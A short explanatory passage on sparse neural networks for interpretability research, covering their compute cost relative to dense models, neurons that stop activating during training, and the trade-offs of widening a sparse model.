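Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Many of their neurons also stop activating during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge. Widening a sparse model while holding its number of non-zero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its circuits, but a dense model using the same compute predicts far better.
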